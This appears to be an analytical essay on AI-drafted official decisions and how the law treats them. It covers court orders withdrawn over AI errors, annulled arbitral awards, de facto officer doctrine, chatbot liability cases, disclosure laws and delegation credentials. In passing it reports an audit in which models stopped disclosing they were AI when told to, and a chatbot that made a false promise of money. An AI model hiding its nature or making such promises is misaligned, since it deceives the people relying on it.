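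Concealed authorship is harder to detect than covert impersonation, in which the signature is false and a call to the right office can expose the fraud. When authorship is concealed, the officer really did sign the decision, and usually only he, his staff and the software company have any record of where the result came from. Most known cases came to light because the AI made a conspicuous mistake. Nobody would have noticed a competent draft, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is.

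### Two American court orders withdrawn in 2025

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that stopped the state from enforcing a ban on diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools (Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025)). The order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law it blocked. It also referred to declarations by four people who "do not appear anywhere in this case", according to a letter to the judge from Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections, and on 1 August he called the mistakes "clerical". He explained AI's role in the order only in October, when Grassley asked him about it.

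Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", and that the court had mistakenly published an early draft before the usual checks. By "clerical" he meant that nobody had confirmed certain information, not that the legal reasoning or the result was wrong. If he had already decided to block the law, the result was his own and only the text came from elsewhere. His letter doesn't make clear whether he had read the draft.

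Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had issued a faulty opinion three weeks earlier in a shareholders' case against the drug company CorMedix. He withdrew it after a defence lawyer wrote to him about the mistakes. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had done research with ChatGPT "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Here too, the court had published an early draft by mistake. The intern had concealed the use of AI from the judge as well as the parties, so requiring judges to disclose their own use of AI would not have helped. In a footnote to the final opinion, Neals acknowledged the withdrawn draft but did not mention AI.

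Both judges then changed their rules. Neals put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting, which he had previously only told his staff about. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of all the cases cited. These checks should catch invented cases, but they do much less to ensure that the judge has weighed the arguments himself.

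National rules are weaker. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges on 31 July, after both faulty orders but before either judge explained them. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends that users verify everything AI produces. On disclosure, it recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. A federal judge told Law360 for *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy.

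### Proving that AI wrote a ruling

A party who suspects that AI secretly wrote a decision has to prove it, usually without access to the decision-maker's computer. John LaPaglia, a customer of the online game store Steam, lost an antitrust arbitration against its owner, Valve. In 2025 he asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had let AI decide for him.

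The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the main arguments. According to LaPaglia, the award contained claims that were untrue or that nobody had raised at the hearing, such as a remark that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with "horror elements". His lawyer's law clerk had asked ChatGPT about the paragraph containing that remark, and ChatGPT had replied that it was probably AI-generated. LaPaglia also alleged that Saydah had mentioned using AI to write articles and wanted to finish quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos Islands (Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI*).

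This evidence was weak. People also put irrelevant and mistaken facts into long documents, and a chatbot's opinion on whether a chatbot wrote a paragraph is close to worthless. Valve pointed out that the test covered one paragraph of a 27-page award, and that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for a brief full of citations that AI had made up.

LaPaglia's legal argument was better than his evidence. Both sides had agreed to "a neutral arbitrator" who would give a written decision with reasons, and LaPaglia argued that courts cancel awards when an arbitrator lets somebody else decide. The court never ruled on this argument. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the case because it did not involve more than $75,000, as it had to for a federal court to hear it.

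A Quebec court did address the question the following April. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment of an arbitral award because of AI-generated reasoning. A medical clinic had claimed C$1,225,000 from a health authority, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had dismissed the claim because the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline. He cited one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier award, none of which existed. The judge concluded, without needing expert evidence, that Jeanniot had improperly delegated his decision-making.

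Jeanniot told a legal magazine that he had written the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he decided the case and the AI added only the citations. The judge relied partly on the principle that whoever decides a case must hear it (Sookman (2026)). That principle is a good objection to letting a program choose the winner, but a weaker one to letting it add citations to a finished ruling. Still, the invented sources were the only legal authorities in the award, so the clinic had no legal reasoning it could check. The judge accepted that an award could stand despite "minimal or peripheral" use of AI. The annulment therefore seems right, though more because the reasons were worthless than because a machine had made the decision.

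A better AI tool would have given Jeanniot real cases, and his award would then probably have stood, even though he would have relied on AI just as much. As AI systems invent fewer sources, the kind of evidence that exposed him will become rarer.

### What English judges may leave to AI

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, allows AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making" in England and Wales. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice.

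Courts have run pilots in which AI transcribes and summarises material, suggests redactions, builds chronologies, analyses documents and puts text into plainer language. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not decide a case or replace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom and have no access to the web. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output and "remains fully accountable" for it.

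In the uses of AI that Birss has publicly described, the judge usually works first. A judge writes a judgment in the normal way, and AI then suggests what to remove to keep the people in it anonymous, which the judge can accept or ignore (New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026)). According to Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, AI has also flagged details that would identify someone only when read together. Birss said he knew of no judge who used AI to write entire judgments, and that it would be "ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for a case that doesn't exist (Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*).

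The judiciary promises "transparency" in how it adopts AI, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News mentions a duty to tell parties when AI helped with their case. The judiciary's first guidance on AI, from December 2023, told judges that they did not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. That is reasonable when AI is used for a transcript, but if a judge used it for more than the statement allows, the parties would have little chance of finding out. Users of the American Arbitration Association's openly artificial arbitrator, by contrast, know what the program does.

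### When the decision stops being the judge's

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of these, more than 60 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. The last column of this table is a suggestion about what the judge must still do and isn't part of the survey.

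| Use of AI | Judges who reported it | What the judge must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | Under 10% | Correct errors that matter |
| Legal research | 30.0% | Read the authorities she relies on |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | Read the evidence that matters |
| Editing orders and other filed documents | 2.7% | Accept or reject the changes |
| Drafting orders and other filed documents | 1.8% | Choose the result and check the reasons |
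| Informing decisions | 4.5% | Weigh the advice against the parties' arguments |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | Reach her own view before adopting the result |

Two judges (1.8 per cent) reported using AI to "make decisions", a phrase the question didn't define and that could include something as minor as choosing a hearing date. Judges may also have under-reported their use. Fifteen reported using at least one AI tool, then ticked "I don't use AI in my work" a few questions later. Some did not know whether their staff used AI, and about a quarter had no official policy for their chambers.

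A person who holds a role can have a program draft a decision and still be the one who makes it, as long as her own view of the case could have changed the result. Suppose a judge hears a dispute over unpaid rent, decides for the tenant, has a program write up her reasons and checks each step. The decision is hers, even if the program wrote every sentence. But if she would have signed a draft in the landlord's favour just as readily, the program decided the case.

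By this test, a judge can lose control of a decision before anyone drafts it. If an AI summary leaves out the tenant's letters about a broken boiler, the judge may think hard and still reach a result that the omission determined. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) make a similar point in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, where whoever controls which evidence and alternatives a research team sees can shape its decision without having any right to approve it. A summary that nobody checks can therefore be more dangerous than a full draft that the judge compares with the evidence.

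Bergstra's theory doesn't capture this loss of control well, because in his terms the judge who issues the ruling has still taken the decision. That fairly describes the ruling's effect, but the losing party is complaining that nobody with the power to decide considered the case.

### Law clerks and civil servants

In the United States, law clerks often write the first draft of a judge's opinion, and few litigants object. The Quebec judge cited clerks and research assistants as an example of acceptable help, provided the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. It is not obvious why a judge who may sign a clerk's draft shouldn't sign one written by a program.

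When a judge signs an opinion that a clerk drafted, nobody is deceived, because everyone knows about clerks and lawyers expect one to read their papers. The judge also chooses her clerks, discusses cases with them and can ask why a draft ignores an argument. She can ask a language model the same question, but its explanation may not describe what actually produced the draft.

Another difference is that clerks don't all make the same mistakes. If one clerk misunderstands a statute, the error probably stays in one court. If hundreds of the 1,738 judges in the population that Jaitley and colleagues sampled rely on the same model, they may all make the same error, and an appeal court that uses the model could miss it.

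The comparison also shows that some of the worry about AI applies to human assistants too. A judge who signs a clerk's draft without thinking about the case fails the parties in the same way. The US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which livestock traders objected that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without considering the evidence. The Court held that assistants may sift and analyse evidence, but that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the deciding officer must consider the evidence himself. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that the Secretary should not have had to answer questions about how he reached his decision. Officials therefore had a duty to think about the case, but the people affected had hardly any way to check whether they had.

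Ministers depend on their staff even more than judges do. In *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal upheld the wartime requisition of a factory although a civil servant had made the decision without the minister considering it. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. The official's decision therefore counts in law as the minister's, even if the minister never thought about it. If a minister conceals that an AI wrote such a decision, the public may lose only the civil servant's judgment, since the minister's was never involved.

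Even ministers have to make some decisions themselves. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention without trial in the 1970s. A junior minister had ordered the detention of Adams, who later led the party Sinn Féin, but the law required the Secretary of State to consider the order personally. How much help a decision-maker may take therefore depends on how personal the duty is. Parties who choose a particular arbitrator are paying for that person's judgment. The losing salt suppliers have a weaker claim to the purchasing officer's own judgment, and might reasonably care more about whether the program compared their bids correctly.

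### Whether a human signature is a safeguard

Courts and governments usually answer these worries by requiring a person to approve what AI produces. Zheng and colleagues argue that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation in practice. Otherwise it risks becoming a formality. They are writing about science, but research on insurance and public services suggests that the same conditions matter in those fields.

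Reviewers often lack time to check the decisions they approve. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had approved the refusal of more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to assess a medical claim. At ten minutes each, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster.

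Some reviewers have little freedom to change a computer's result. From 2014, a computer program in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Observers blamed lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. In Australia, care assessors originally had no power to change the funding result.

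Other evidence suggests that human review can work when reviewers have their own source of information. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made a program show staff the wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They could compare the scores with information about the family and what the caller had reported.

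Judges are better placed than most reviewers to check an AI's draft. Federal judges like Wingate and Neals hold their posts for life, so nobody can sack them for rejecting a draft, and they can read everything the parties filed. But they are short of time. Wingate mentioned his "very busy docket" in his letter, and a judge who adopts AI to get through more cases will be tempted to spend the time saved on further cases rather than on checking. She may not face public pressure to check either, since in the experiments by Chen and colleagues even a minimal human review made an algorithm's decisions seem much fairer.

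A court could test whether its judges are paying attention to the AI drafts they review by planting mistakes in some of them. Counting how often the judges disagree with the drafts doesn't show this, because a low rate could also mean that the system is nearly always right. Airports run a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray pictures that security staff check. Suppose a court slipped 20 drafts with a serious error into every 1,000 that its judges reviewed, and withdrew them before anyone could issue them. If the judges caught 18, their signatures would be a real safeguard against errors of that kind. If they caught three, the court would know they were approving drafts they had not properly examined.

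## Whether an impostor's decisions stand

A court that caught its judges signing drafts they had not read would also have to decide what to do about the rulings it had already issued. People might have sold their homes or gone to prison because of those rulings. Judges have long faced a similar problem with officials who turned out never to have legally held their posts. The model by Marino and colleagues does not settle whether an act without power achieves its intended effect. In law, it sometimes does. Under the de facto officer doctrine, the main rule for public posts, the acts of someone who holds an office in fact but not in law can still be valid. For companies, the nearest rule is apparent authority.

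### Officials with no right to their posts

Tennessee once required its judges to be at least thirty, but a younger man became a judge anyway. The state's highest court held that he could be removed through the proper procedure, but that his acts were binding until then. Otherwise, anyone who had lost a case before him could have reopened it by proving he was too young. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) mentions this case and explains that courts uphold such acts to protect the public, who cannot be expected to investigate whether an official holds office lawfully before dealing with him.

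Norton lost his suit against Shelby County, Tennessee, for payment on 29 county bonds of $1,000 each. A board of commissioners had issued the bonds to buy $300,000 of railway shares. The state legislature had created the board in 1867 and given it the powers of the county's court, which consisted of elected justices of the peace. The state's highest court later held that the board had never lawfully existed. The county had received the shares and had already paid off many of the other bonds, but the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can be an officer, even in fact, "if there be no office to fill".

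Where the office does exist, the Court accepted a Connecticut judge's list of four situations in which the occupant's acts bind the public:

- Nobody knows of an appointment, but the person's reputation leads people to obey without asking.
- The appointment is valid, but the officer skipped a requirement such as taking an oath.
- The appointment is void, for example because the officer was ineligible, and the public doesn't know.
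- The appointment was made under an unconstitutional law that no court had yet struck down.

A prompt objection can defeat the doctrine. Ryder, a convicted member of the US Coast Guard, appealed to a military court where two of the three judges were civilians appointed by a government lawyer. The Constitution reserves such appointments for the President, a court or the head of a department, and Ryder raised this with those same judges. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously gave him a new hearing. A century earlier, the Court had refused to help a defendant named Ball, who had not objected to his judge's authority at sentencing. Ryder's claim was also more serious than Ball's because it concerned the constitutional power to appoint judges, not just the assignment of an existing judge to another district.

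English law also requires the decision-maker to have honestly believed that he had authority. Edgar Coppard sued the customs authority over a breach of contract that had led to his bankruptcy, and the judge awarded him £2. Coppard then discovered that the judge could hear technology and construction cases in the High Court but, because of an administrative oversight, had no authority to hear his. In *Coppard v Customs and Excise* (2003), the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment because the judge had honestly thought that his appointment covered cases like Coppard's.

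The court held that the doctrine gives such a judge real authority, rather than only validating his rulings. It had to go this far because European human rights law entitles people to a tribunal "established by law". But the doctrine covers only those "believed by themselves and the world" to have the power they use. Someone who knows he has no authority, or deliberately ignores that fact when it is obvious, is a "usurper", and the doctrine cannot validate his acts. The following year, in *Baldock v Webster and Others*, the same court upheld the decision of a part-time judge who had exceeded his powers but could assume that the case was properly before him.

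The condition about usurpers is hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting the public. A litigant cannot know what a judge knows, just as Pintarich could not know what his tax officer was thinking. The usurper's victims are innocent too. One of the *Coppard* judges had acknowledged this in an earlier case, but thought it went "entirely against the grain" to validate a knowing impostor's acts. The American list does not mention the officer's own beliefs.

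### Appearances that an organisation creates

In August 1956, Mrs Hoddeson went to a New Jersey furniture store to buy bedroom furniture. A man showed her round, took $168.50 in cash and promised delivery in September. The furniture never came, and the store, which had no record of the sale, argued that the man was an impostor.

A jury sided with the customer, but the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed the verdict in *Hoddeson v. Koos Bros* (1957) because she had shown only that the man behaved like a salesman. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of American agency law, apparent authority requires a reasonable belief, traceable to something the organisation did, that someone may act for it. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, likewise excludes an appearance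 of authority that comes "solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

The judges still gave Mrs Hoddeson a new trial. They said a store's duty to its customers goes beyond keeping the aisles safe, and thought that a store that carelessly lets an impostor work its sales floor might lose the right to deny that he was its salesman.

It is less clear whether a program can have apparent authority. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent. But a court can reach a result similar to apparent authority by treating the program as the organisation's own means of communicating with its customers.

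The best-known case involved a chatbot on Air Canada's website, though it did not concern apparent authority. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site stated that the airline did not accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

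In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

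The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules, or that its answer was a binding promise. It awarded damages equal to the difference between the full and reduced fares, which is about what a binding promise would have been worth. But if a customer would have paid full fare anyway, a promise could still entitle them to the refund, while a claim for misrepresentation would probably fail because the wrong answer had caused no loss.

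Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) uses the Air Canada case to argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post from a Syracuse University law journal, instead focuses on what a business led customers to believe its chatbot could do. In its example, a British business's chatbot gave a customer an 80 per cent discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court had to decide whether the discount was binding.

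A Chinese court has rejected a claim based on a chatbot's promise. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a general-purpose chatbot gave a man false information about a university campus, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the chatbot was not its provider's agent, representative or messenger, and that the man could not reasonably rely on the promise. This is consistent with the Canadian ruling, because an airline that offers a chatbot to answer questions about its own fares invites customers to believe the answers, whereas this provider had displayed prominent warnings and had done nothing to suggest that its chatbot could commit it to paying money.

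American courts have barely begun to address these questions. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that had barred the AI company Perplexity from letting users shop on Amazon through its AI assistant. The case concerned a law against unauthorised access to computers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. Amazon then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the legal site FindLaw.

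These cases all involve private companies. It is much harder to hold a public body to a decision because whoever made it appeared to have authority. In 1947, the US Supreme Court held that a federal crop insurance agency did not have to pay Idaho farmers for a lost wheat crop, although local officials had told them the whole crop was insurable. The regulations excluded most of it, and the farmers bore the risk that the officials were wrong.

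### Three building permits

Suppose a homeowner gets a permit, spends $40,000 building a garage, and only then learns where the permit came from. City law provides for an officer with the power to grant permits, and the garage complies with the building code. Compliance matters because the de facto officer doctrine can cure a defect in who made a decision, but it would not make a forbidden garage legal. No court seems to have ruled on a permit like those in the table, so the results there are reasoned by analogy.

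| How the permit came about | Who made it look official | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The building department's program granted it and signed it "D. Moss, Permit Officer", a person who doesn't exist | The department | It stands |
| A fraudster's program, posing as D. Moss, emailed it after collecting a fee | The fraudster | It is void |
| The real permit officer signed an AI-written permit unread | The officer, who had the power to sign it | It stands unless someone challenges it successfully |

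The department's permit is the most complicated case. If the law gives the power to the department and allows automation, the permit is valid as the department's own act. If only a human officer may grant permits, the homeowner needs the de facto officer doctrine. The office exists, unlike the one in *Norton*, and the department's conduct gave "D. Moss" the reputation of holding it. The homeowner could not have known that Moss was a program, and demolishing the garage would punish him for the city's deception. A court would have even more reason to uphold the permits if the program had issued 5,000 of them, which unfortunately makes permits safer when the concealment is more widespread.

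An English court might hesitate to uphold the permit because of *Coppard*. The program may have no beliefs about its own authority, but the managers who invented Moss knew that no such officer existed. If their knowledge counts, Moss is a usurper. The permit should probably still stand, because *Coppard* concerned judges and voiding the permit would harm the homeowner, not the managers.

Someone whom "Moss" had refused a permit would want the opposite result. Under *Ryder*, people who object promptly have a stronger case, but nobody can object that a program made the decision until they know it did. A court could fairly ask whether the applicant objected soon after finding out. Even that might not be enough, since Coppard also learned of the defect only after judgment, and lost.

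The fraudster's permit fails almost every test. The office exists, but the fraudster never occupied it, and one deceived homeowner does not amount to a public reputation. The city also did not create the appearance of authority. The homeowner's best argument is that the city was careless, the same kind of argument that was left open to Mrs Hoddeson. For example, the email might have come from a city account that staff had known for weeks was hacked. The crop insurance case makes this hard to argue against a public body, and success would more plausibly bring compensation than a valid permit.

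When the real officer signs a permit without reading it, he validly holds the office, so the de facto officer doctrine is not needed. The complaint is that he never used his judgment. Even under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, he arguably reached a conclusion, because he meant to grant whatever was in the pile, whereas the tax officer had concluded nothing about the interest. A neighbour who challenged the permit would also struggle to prove that the officer hadn't read it. LaPaglia made a similar complaint about his arbitrator, but the case ended without a ruling on the point. A challenge would be stronger if the permit required discretion, such as an exception to a height limit, because the decision would then depend on the officer's judgment.

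### Authority or only its appearance

These results count against Bergstra's exception if he meant covert impersonation. The fraudster's program has only its disguise, and the permit it grants is void. The department's permit probably stands, but it does so because of the department's official authority and the homeowner's reliance. Where the law allows automation, the permit would be just as valid if it stated that a program had granted it. Air Canada was likewise liable although nobody had mistaken its chatbot for an employee. People can accept a disguised program's authority until someone discovers the disguise, but the disguise does not give the program a role.

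*Coppard* is the best evidence for the other side, because there the appearance of authority became real authority. But the judge shared the public's mistake, unlike a deliberate impersonator. The closest artificial equivalent would be a program that sincerely took itself for the permit officer, much as the model running Anthropic's shop seemed to take itself for a person, and a court would probably not extend the doctrine to it. The American version gives the officer even less, since his acts are valid only "so far as they involve the interests of the public and third persons", and he can lose the post at any time, like the Tennessee judge who was too young.

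A disguise does help in one respect, though. If the law reserves a post for human beings, the third situation on the American list protects people who deal with "D. Moss", because they cannot see that the officer is ineligible. It does not protect people who deal with an openly artificial officer. The fourth situation could protect them if a court later struck down the law that appointed the program, but only if the post itself was lawful. A council that wants its salt suppliers to be safe should therefore appoint its program to the existing post of purchasing officer. If it created a new post of awarding agent and a court found the ordinance invalid, the program's awards could be worthless, as Norton's bonds were.

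## Disclosure duties, reserved titles and proof of authority

A court may uphold a permit from an invented officer, but by then the homeowner has built the garage and hired a lawyer. To prevent such confusion, some laws require organisations to disclose that people are dealing with AI, and others reserve certain titles and decisions for humans. Engineers have also designed digital credentials that let an agent prove who authorised it. Each remedy works against only some kinds of deception.

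| Remedy | A bank's program calls itself "Marcus from the loans team" | A criminal clones the purchasing officer's voice | The officer issues a chatbot's choice as his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose AI | Prevents it, if the bank obeys | No help, because criminals ignore the duty | Usually doesn't apply |
| Ban on using a title | No help, unless Marcus claims a protected title | No help | Doesn't apply |
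| Rule that a human must decide | Makes the refusal unlawful | No help | Makes the award unlawful, but is hard to enforce |
| Signed credential | Shows that the bank authorised the program | Exposes the fraud, if the supplier checks | No help, because the officer's signature is real |

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed other parts of the Act, did not delay this duty. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the amendment only gave providers of older generative systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

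A provider need not disclose what is already obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant available only to professional programmers, but not a help-desk chatbot, because customers may take the chatbot's replies for a person's.

A bank that puts Marcus into service under its own name would therefore break the rule. The Commission also expects a system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks, so a provider could not lawfully build in the instruction "Never say you are AI". In the *RealityTest* audit, even the models most likely to disclose that they were AI stopped doing so when given that instruction. The police, however, can use an undercover AI agent that hides what it is if a law authorises it.

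In the Commission's view, agents that make bookings or conclude contracts must disclose who they are acting for, as well as that they are AI. This would help the salt supplier more than knowing only that it is dealing with an AI. But Article 50 itself mentions only the disclosure that they are AI, and the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a court might disagree.

### American disclosure laws

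In the United States, the duty to disclose depends on the state and on what the bot is doing. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. It leaves out Maine, New Jersey, Utah and Texas, which have their own disclosure rules.

Maine's rule covers any trade with consumers in which a bot might pass for a human. Plaintiffs don't have to prove that the bot misled anyone, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). California's older law is much narrower. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* explains that the law requires disclosure only when a bot knowingly deceives someone to encourage a sale or influence an election, and that intent is hard to prove.

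In Utah, a business generally has to disclose that it is using AI only if a consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request", although regulated professions must disclose it unprompted in higher-risk dealings (Wiley Connect, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*). *RealityTest* suggests that most people don't ask directly, so a rule that depends on a request will not help most of them.

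The disclosure rule most relevant to public officials is in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, which requires government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, even when that would be obvious. This avoids arguments about what a reasonable person would have noticed.

### Whether disclosure reaches concealed authorship

Most of these duties cover only direct conversation with a machine. When a purchasing officer pastes the bids into a chatbot and sends out its choice, the supplier hears from the officer, so Article 50's main duty does not apply. The Commission gives the similar example of customer service staff who use AI to help them write to customers. It adds that a company can't avoid disclosure merely because a human could have stepped in.

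Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including the administration of justice, to label the text when it is published. The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility, but cursory approval doesn't count as review. A court that published an AI-written ruling would therefore arguably have to label it if the judge had signed it unread, but not if she had checked it carefully. This distinction is sensible, but an outsider could seldom prove whether the judge had properly reviewed the ruling. The duty also doesn't cover private correspondence, such as a letter refusing one person a benefit.

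In Europe, Article 26 comes closest to covering concealed authorship. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems to make or assist in decisions about people must tell those people that they are doing so. The high-risk list includes systems for scoring credit, deciding on public benefits and helping judges interpret the law. A judge who consulted an ordinary chatbot might escape the duty, because the classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose. The duty is not yet in force. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the Omnibus postponed the rules for most such systems to 2 December 2027.

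Since January 2026, California's SB 524 has applied to police reports that AI drafts from body-camera recordings or an officer's dictation (AW Attorneys' *SB 524*). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, such a report must identify the AI program and carry the officer's signature, and an AI draft does not count as the officer's own statement. A defence lawyer who reads the disclosure can ask which details the officer remembers and which came from the program. The law doesn't cover other agencies' documents, but a similar rule for permits or benefit refusals would be easy to write.

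### Titles and decisions reserved for humans

The AI "neurosurgeon" in Diep's experiment described medical training it never had. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits a chatbot from implying it holds a health-care licence. Oregon's HB 2748, passed in 2025, bars AI from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". According to Wiley Connect, Nevada prohibits providers from knowingly programming a chatbot to suggest it is a mental health professional.

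Laws that reserve professional titles protect the assumptions people make when they hear one. A patient who hears "nurse" assumes that the speaker has passed examinations and could lose their licence for bad advice. But a chatbot can give the same bad advice without using the title. Licensing laws also do little against a fictitious permit officer, because that job requires no professional licence.

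Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers' software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own circumstances. The near-instant sign-offs reported at Cigna would be very hard to reconcile with that requirement. Insurers may still use AI to recommend a result, so the protection depends on how carefully the professional reviews the recommendation.

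Some jobs are done only by humans even though no law reserves them for humans. SKAI would need legislation to hold a clearly valid board seat, but the French Open has no legal duty to keep its line judges, and Wimbledon replaced its own without legislation.

The US Constitution lists no qualifications for federal judges, so it doesn't expressly require them to be human. But it provides for their pay and lets them serve during "good Behaviour", which implies that they are people. A court would very probably read those words as requiring judges to be human.

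If the law requires a human in a post, decisions made by a machine in that post may be void, but if only custom requires one, people can complain and the decisions still stand. Custom is also easier to abandon quietly, so a legislature that thinks a human should decide would do well to write that into law.

### How a credential works

Neither disclosure laws nor reserved titles help a supplier who hears a cloned voice. She needs something other than the voice to check, such as a digital signature. The signer uses a secret private key to produce a code. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key.

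Agents often log in as their users, and outside services can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends a credential that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it, so that services can see when an agent is acting for a user.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines authorisation exactly. A user *u* has authorised an agent *a* to do *p* at time *t* if and only if:

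- *u* owns *a*.
- *u* has delegated *p* to *a* for a period with a start and an end, and *start* ≤ *t* ≤ *end*.
- *u* has not revoked the delegation.

The city's salt purchase could work like this:

1. On 1 October, the city signs a record that lets its agent award road-salt contracts of up to $200,000 each until 31 March. The record includes the agent's public key.
2. On 10 January, the agent signs a $150,000 award with its own private key and sends it to a supplier with the city's record attached.
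3. The supplier's software checks the city's signature, using a public key from the city's official directory and not from the message. It also checks the agent's signature.
4. The software confirms that the contract is for salt, that the price is within the limit and that the delegation hasn't expired.
5. It looks up the city's list of revoked delegations and finds no entry for this one. The supplier accepts the award and keeps a record of the checks.
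6. On 20 January, city staff discover that the agent has been ignoring cheap bids, and they revoke the delegation. If the agent sends another award the next day, it passes steps 3 and 4 but fails step 5.

A criminal with only a cloned voice fails at step 3, but one who steals the agent's private key passes every check until the city finds out. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* reserves the word "impersonation" for cases like the second, in which an agent presents valid proof of an identity that belongs to someone else. With credentials, security therefore depends on guarding a key rather than recognising a voice. This is an improvement because a stolen key, unlike the officer's voice, can be cancelled by the city.

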